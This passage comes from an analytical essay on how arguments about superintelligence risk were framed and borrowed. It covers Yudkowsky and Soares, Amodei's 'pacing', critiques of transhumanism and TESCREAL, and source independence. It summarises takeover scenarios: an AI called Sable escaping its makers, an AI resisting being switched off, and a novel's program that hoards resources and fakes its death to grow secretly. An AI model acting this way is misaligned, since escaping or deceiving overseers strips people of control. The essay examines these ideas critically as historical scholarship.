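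The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its makers and eventually builds its own molecular machinery. Yudkowsky had used nanotechnology in roughly the same way in 2008, as an example of what a superior mind might do. A reader who agrees with Richard Smalley about assemblers can replace the machinery with a disease without changing the argument about goals, though the AI would then need robots or surviving people to keep its power stations running.

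*The Guardian*'s reviewer found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Clara Collier argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that Yudkowsky and Soares still relied on a sudden jump in ability but had largely stopped making the case for one. The omission matters because they think researchers will get only one attempt. If machines improve gradually, engineers can study the failures of weaker systems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares replied to such objections that lessons from a system too weak to take over may not apply to one that can. They may be right, but readers need some reason to expect the two systems to differ that much, which the idea of an intelligence explosion used to provide.

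### Slowing down

In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers published a paper about the intelligence explosion, using that term. According to Fisher and Severini, Hinton was the most-cited researcher in computer and cognitive science when he left Google in 2023. Proponents of the argument therefore no longer had to rely on a conversation with von Neumann for authority. Hinton's standing is better evidence about neural networks than about the fate of humanity, as he seems to know. He has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

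In the same month, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". An open letter that year had almost the same title, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei asked companies to develop AI more slowly, whereas Joy had wanted scientists to give up some research, and Yudkowsky and Soares wanted governments to forbid it. Like the Foresight Institute, Amodei promoted the technology he warned about.

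Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, an industry agreement on speed, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own, and promised to do so. The other two steps require competitors to agree and trust one another, which the United States and the Soviet Union failed to do in 1946. Von Neumann doubted in 1955 that such restraint could last.

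## What does the borrowing show about how the case was framed?

Dario Amodei asked AI companies to slow down while he was running one. Eric Drexler had promoted nanotechnology while warning about it, and I. J. Good had thought that an ultraintelligent machine might save humanity or exterminate it. The hopes and the fears came from the same people so often that historians and critics have tried to explain why, and their explanations are very different.

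### Warning as a form of promotion

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, gives the most distrustful explanation. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers, and Gleiberman calls it a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that by the late 1990s, the Extropians' hostility to government had begun to embarrass transhumanists who wanted universities and officials to listen to them. In a 2002 strategy document, the transhumanist James Hughes advised them to focus on making new technologies safe and sharing them fairly. She says they kept their goals, such as superintelligence, space colonies and an end to ageing, but changed the reasons they gave for them.

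Gleiberman calls the technique "inoculation", which means admitting a project's faults in advance to protect it from stronger criticism. It also narrows the choice, because if superintelligent machines are coming whatever anyone does, people can only ask whether the machines will be safe, not whether to build them. She adds that money given for safety can speed up the technology it is supposed to make safe. Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and OpenAI later released ChatGPT, which set off a race to build larger models.

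Her dates are a problem. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024), a history of transhumanist politics, cites a 1999 transhumanist FAQ that already discussed "species-destroying scenarios" from which nobody could learn by trial and error. Drexler and Vernor Vinge had published their warnings even earlier. Hughes may have persuaded transhumanists to talk more about safety, but he did not give them the idea.

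The theory of inoculation is also hard to test, because a transhumanist's denial and admission of the dangers both count as promoting the technology, with admission counted as the cleverer way to do it. Samuel Butler argued the same way in 1863, when he took any refusal to destroy the machines as proof that people were already their servants.

Calls for a ban are a fairer test of whether the warnings serve as advertising, because hardly anyone promotes a product by asking governments to forbid it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Gleiberman names among the thinkers behind the movement, now wants governments to forbid superintelligence. Her account fits Nick Bostrom better. He classed a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential disaster, and she quotes him as saying that it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence. She also grants that many people,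 including herself, are worried about these technologies, and a worry can be justified even if it is useful to somebody.

### Different pictures of the future

Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, finds several agendas among the transhumanists, whom Gleiberman treats as having only one. She studied mainly American writing since the 1960s on superintelligence, nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them). She distinguishes three conceptions of the future and connects each with a different liberal idea about what drives history. She connects the Promethean conception with individuals' freedom to remake themselves with technology, the spontaneous with the market's ability to organise what people know, and the scalar with the rational adding-up of everyone's interests over the long term.

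Those ideas lead to different policies. Max More's principle of Spontaneous Order relies on the market, so a regulator looks like an obstacle. Bostrom adds up the interests of an enormous number of future people, so a regulator who reduces the risk of extinction even slightly looks well worth having. Bell and Taillandier find that More rejected the state altogether, while Bostrom wanted states and companies to act together against existential risks.

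In the essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier also describes a change in mood. The stories range from libertarian ones about revolutionary change to conservative ones about preserving intelligence and civilisation. The change shifts the burden of proof from a new technology's critics to its makers. When the aim is to preserve what exists rather than to expand, the makers have to show that the technology won't do harm, instead of critics having to show that it will.

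Sorting the texts this way doesn't explain why the authors changed their views, and Yudkowsky's case suggests that arguments were part of the reason. He stopped seeing the rapid building of a superintelligence as a rescue once he no longer believed that it would work out morality for itself. A historian who explains the change only by the politics of the time leaves out the reason he gave.

### An older ancestry

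The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, Beard's co-author, trace the ideas back much further. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the very distant future should be a priority). *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their paper as an explanation of how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI.

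Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the goal of building one machine that knows everything come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say the movement's racism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those pursuing this goal, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid answering for the harm they already do. They want researchers to abandon the goal and build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can write safety procedures.

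Good evidence supports part of the ancestry. Bell and Taillandier write that Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a well-known eugenicist. J. B. S. Haldane, whose *Daedalus* (1924) influenced most later transhumanists, wanted to prevent the birth of what he called the "inevitably inefficient one per cent" of the population. Some of this thinking survived in the literature on risk. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children until civilisation can no longer sustain itself, though he thought genetic engineering would make the problem irrelevant long before then.

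But a shared origin in eugenics does not show how much later thinkers took from it. Haldane and Huxley also attacked Nazi race science, and eugenics appealed to people of almost every political party in the 1920s. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were eugenicists too, and people who hate their politics still use their methods. The link to eugenics also fits the hopes for transformative technology better than the fears about it. Norbert Wiener worried about machines that follow instructions literally, and Drexler worried about replicators that escape. Neither worry depends on a belief that some people are better than others. Gebru and Torres may have explained why some people want to build a superintelligent machine, but they have not shown that it would be safe.

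The charge that the movement is ideological does not depend on eugenics. The futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, whom Max More admired, claimed in the 1970s that new technology was making the political left and right obsolete. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* argues that this claim is itself political, because anyone who accepts it must treat technological progress as an obligation.

Transhumanists have preferred to trace their movement to other thinkers. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom cites Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, who wrote in 1486 that man has no ready-made form and is responsible for shaping himself. Readers who start with Pico will see transhumanism as a continuation of the Renaissance, while those who start with Huxley will see it as a continuation of eugenics. Both men said roughly what later writers report, but choosing between them frames the movement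 by determining what readers will compare it with.

### A quarrel about history

Fisher and Severini ask why anyone thinks AI will transform society, rather than whether it will help or harm people. They argue that believers and sceptics disagree less about the technology than about history. The two sides differ on questions that experiments may never settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can sensibly forecast, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. If so, knowing how to build AI does not qualify anyone to say where it is leading, and governments should also consult historians and philosophers.

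Fisher and Severini's argument fits much of the older literature. Henry Adams and Ray Kurzweil both began with measurements of one technology and extended them to all of history, choosing the earlier milestones themselves. Fisher and Severini also point out that believing something is inevitable can make it happen. If enough companies and governments are sure that somebody will build a general AI, each will try to be first, and their competition may bring it about.

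But Fisher and Severini themselves rely on data. Their best evidence against endless acceleration is the measured fall in research productivity, which they could not use if the question were purely philosophical. Economists can measure whether a given amount of research produces more or less than it used to, although they cannot be sure the trend will continue. The question about biology also matters less than it seems, because a machine that did most of the world's work would transform society even if philosophers refused to call it intelligent. People fall back on their views of history where measurements are missing, so the argument should lose force as economists and AI researchers collect more data.

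### Many minds

All these interpretations trace the framing to one main source, whether a strategy, a political tradition or a theory of history. Luke Muehlhauser, who compiled a timeline of early arguments about AI, concluded that the ideas had changed gradually as they passed from person to person over many decades, rather than coming from a "Few Great Men".

His entries support him. In the novel *Colossus* (1966), Dennis Feltham Jones imagined the United States and the Soviet Union racing to build superintelligent computers, one of which takes over the world. Cade predicted much the same race that year. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program that spreads between computers learns to improve itself, acquires resources and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. In 1982 Good suggested that since philosophers had not solved the problems of ethics in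 2,500 years, people might have to build the ultraintelligent machine first and ask it for the answers. These works share no obvious political programme. Bell and Taillandier add an even older example from *Daedalus*, where Haldane wrote that humanity must "adjust its morality to its powers", three decades before John von Neumann argued that technology was outrunning politics.

A search for forerunners is bound to find some, though. One reader accused Muehlhauser of cherry-picking because his timeline left out the sceptics. When Muehlhauser asked for examples of criticism from before 1993, the reader answered that people don't criticise an idea until it becomes popular. But there was at least one example, the editorial note to Good's 1962 chapter. Muehlhauser's list includes the chapter but not the note.

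Even a complete history would not settle whether the arguments are sound. Accepting or rejecting a claim simply because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Chemists could test the structure without trusting the dream. In the same way, a reader who can check every step of an argument does not need to know whether a eugenicist or a great mathematician wrote it.

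Few readers can check every step of an argument, so they take someone's word that a replicator is feasible, that a trend will continue or that a risk is about one in four. It then matters where the author got the claim and whether anyone else reached it independently.

### Four witnesses or one

Suppose you think a claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Then a witness supports it. If witnesses of this kind are three times as likely to support a true claim as a false one, Bayes's rule says that you should multiply the odds by three. With *n* independent witnesses, the odds become 3ⁿ to 9:

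| Independent witnesses | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

Four independent witnesses raise the probability to 90 per cent. If three of them are only repeating the first, they add no evidence, and the probability should be 25 per cent. Treating all four as independent would then make the odds 27 times too high.

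Vinge, Damien Broderick, and Fisher and Severini all repeat the claim that von Neumann foresaw a singularity, but their only source is one sentence in Stanislaw Ulam's memoir. The warning about gray goo depends almost as heavily on Drexler. Bill Joy copied it from Drexler's book, Bostrom cited Drexler for it, and Martin Rees cited Joy. Robert Freitas is a more valuable source because he did his own calculations, which made an accident look less likely.

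When someone repeats a claim after checking it, that adds some evidence that the claim is true. If each of the three repeaters had examined the claim and was one and a half times as likely to pass it on if it was true than if it was false, the odds would be 3 × 1.5³ to 9, and the probability would be about 53 per cent. Bostrom probably counts as someone who checked the argument for the intelligence explosion. He took the idea from others, but by 2014 he had noticed and named the missing step in Good's argument.

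Writers who haven't read one another can also fail to be independent sources. Nothing suggests that Cade and Jones copied from each other in 1966, but both were watching the same arms race. If the Cold War led them to expect every powerful machine to become a weapon, they would have agreed whether or not that was true of computers. The experts Bostrom surveyed may have had a similar problem, if many had read the same books about the Singularity.

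The critics are not independent either. Gleiberman thanks Taillandier for comments on a draft. Gleiberman's paper and *Cosmos-Politanism* both cite Schuster and Woods. Bell and Taillandier cite Gebru and Torres, as do Fisher and Severini. These scholars' shared suspicion of transhumanism is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

### From copying to improving

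An argument can also lose its support when people apply it to a new subject. A premise that was well founded for nanotechnology may need new evidence for AI, even if its wording stays the same.

Self-replication is the simplest example. Bacteria prove that a small machine can copy itself, and making more copies requires no new discovery. The premise is even more certain for computer programs, which people copy every day. A program that took ten minutes to copy itself onto another computer could fill a million suitable computers in twenty doublings, or 200 minutes. It could then spread no further until somebody built more, just as the replicators in Drexler's calculation could not keep multiplying once their bottle of chemicals ran out.

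Self-improvement requires a discovery at every step, and the growth of bacteria is not evidence of how hard the next discovery will be, so this premise had to be argued separately for AI. Good asserted it without argument, and Yudkowsky's four-year sum assumed it. Robin Hanson noticed the gap in 1996. Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor in 2008 and Bostrom's formula in 2014 showed what researchers would need to measure, but neither author had measured it. The arithmetic of doubling had been convincing for replicators, and it still sounded convincing when applied to ability.

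The argument about AI also assumes that a machine would take over in pursuit of some goal that people get in the way of. This premise had no counterpart in the argument about nanotechnology, because gray goo would destroy the world without having a goal. Writers on AI did build a new case for this premise. Wiener explained how a machine could follow the wrong instruction, Good how it could deal with its operators, and Yudkowsky and Soares why engineers cannot reliably choose its goals. The claim that an AI disaster would be irreversible also depends on this case, because people can switch off computers unless something prevents them, whereas they cannot gather up replicators that have spread on the wind.

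### From the lone attacker to the competing laboratory

Joy feared one angry person with the right knowledge, whom threats and treaties would do little to stop. Much of the later argument is about companies, which need large data centers, publish their results and want to stay in business. Governments can inspect and fine them. Mustafa Suleyman still worried about individuals who could kill on a large scale. But slowing down the companies would do nothing about misuse of the programs they have already released, and keeping a program away from criminals would not make its next version safe.

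The premise that rivals will force one another to hurry also changed its meaning. In Mark Gubrud's account of nanotechnology, a country that won the race would have weapons that obeyed it. A country that builds a machine it cannot control gains no such advantage. Whether there is a reason to race therefore depends on whether the competitors believe they could control the machine. If they all thought it would destroy the winner along with everybody else, each would prefer that nobody built it. That was never true of the atomic bomb, which both sides knew they could keep in storage.

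Fear could still drive governments to build the machine. A government that expects its rival to build it anyway gains little safety by abstaining, since the disaster would reach it too, and it might hope to build the machine more carefully. Cade came closest to facing the problem, because even the leading countries in his prediction gave up control to their machines. Vinge relied on the advantages of automation, which are good reasons to build a machine that obeys. He did not explain why those advantages would tempt anyone who agreed with him that the machine would not obey.

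### From relinquishment to pacing

Joy's relinquishment and Amodei's pacing can fail in different ways. Relinquishment needs a clear rule about what is forbidden, such as the Foresight Institute's rule for replicators, and everyone has to follow it, because one escaped replicator could be enough to cause a disaster. Pacing doesn't need such a rule and can work despite some cheating, but only while the cheaters are behind those who comply.

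Suppose the companies in an agreement are six months ahead of everyone else and stop work for a year. An outsider that keeps going catches up after six months and then takes the lead, so the pause delays the most advanced AI by only six months. However long the pause, the delay can't exceed the members' initial lead unless they persuade the outsider to join or find a way to stop it.

Relinquishment was supposed to remove a danger, while pacing delays it so that people can prepare. Supporters of pacing therefore also need to show that researchers would use the time to learn how to control a superintelligent machine before anyone built one. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a ban because they doubt that experience with weaker systems would teach researchers enough. The premise that researchers would learn this in time was new, and it is still disputed.

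### The authority of physics

Fisher and Severini note that the word "singularity" came from mathematics and physics, and that by one count it has since acquired nine overlapping meanings. A physicist can calculate from a large star's mass that it will collapse into a black hole. Nobody has a similar equation for civilisation, though the word suggests that one exists. Companies can also decide to stop training larger models, but the word suggests an event beyond people's control, like the collapse of a star.

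According to Gleiberman, writers later switched to "intelligence explosion" and "artificial general intelligence" to distance themselves from the early enthusiasts. "Explosion" does little to create that distance, because it is another word from physics and implies rapid improvement. "General intelligence" does not imply this, since someone can believe that machines will match people at every task and still expect them to improve slowly afterwards.

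### The authority of the atomic scientists

Nuclear weapons were the other major source of authority. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by Geoffrey Hinton and many other researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that scientists had declared AI a threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war". Fisher and Severini quote him to show how he made a divided profession sound unanimous. He also changed the claim, because the signatories had put the risks on the same list without saying that they were equally large.

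People listened to the atomic scientists after August 1945 because the scientists had built the bomb and everyone had seen what it did. The researchers of 2023 had built chatbots, and they were warning about machines that did not yet exist. They were more like Leo Szilard in 1939, who warned about a bomb six years before there was one. But Szilard had done an experiment that spring showing that splitting uranium atoms releases extra neutrons, which was evidence that a chain reaction could sustain itself. In 2023 nobody had made an equivalent measurement for machines that improve themselves. The researchers' warning might still be right, but Szilard's success does not make that more likely.

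The comparison also leaves open what to do. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 is a precedent for international control, and the Manhattan Project, which Yudkowsky invoked in 1998, is a precedent for building the technology first. Gleiberman, who thinks vivid warnings help bring about what they describe, cites a different example. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. It wasn't, but the United States built more missiles because of the warning.
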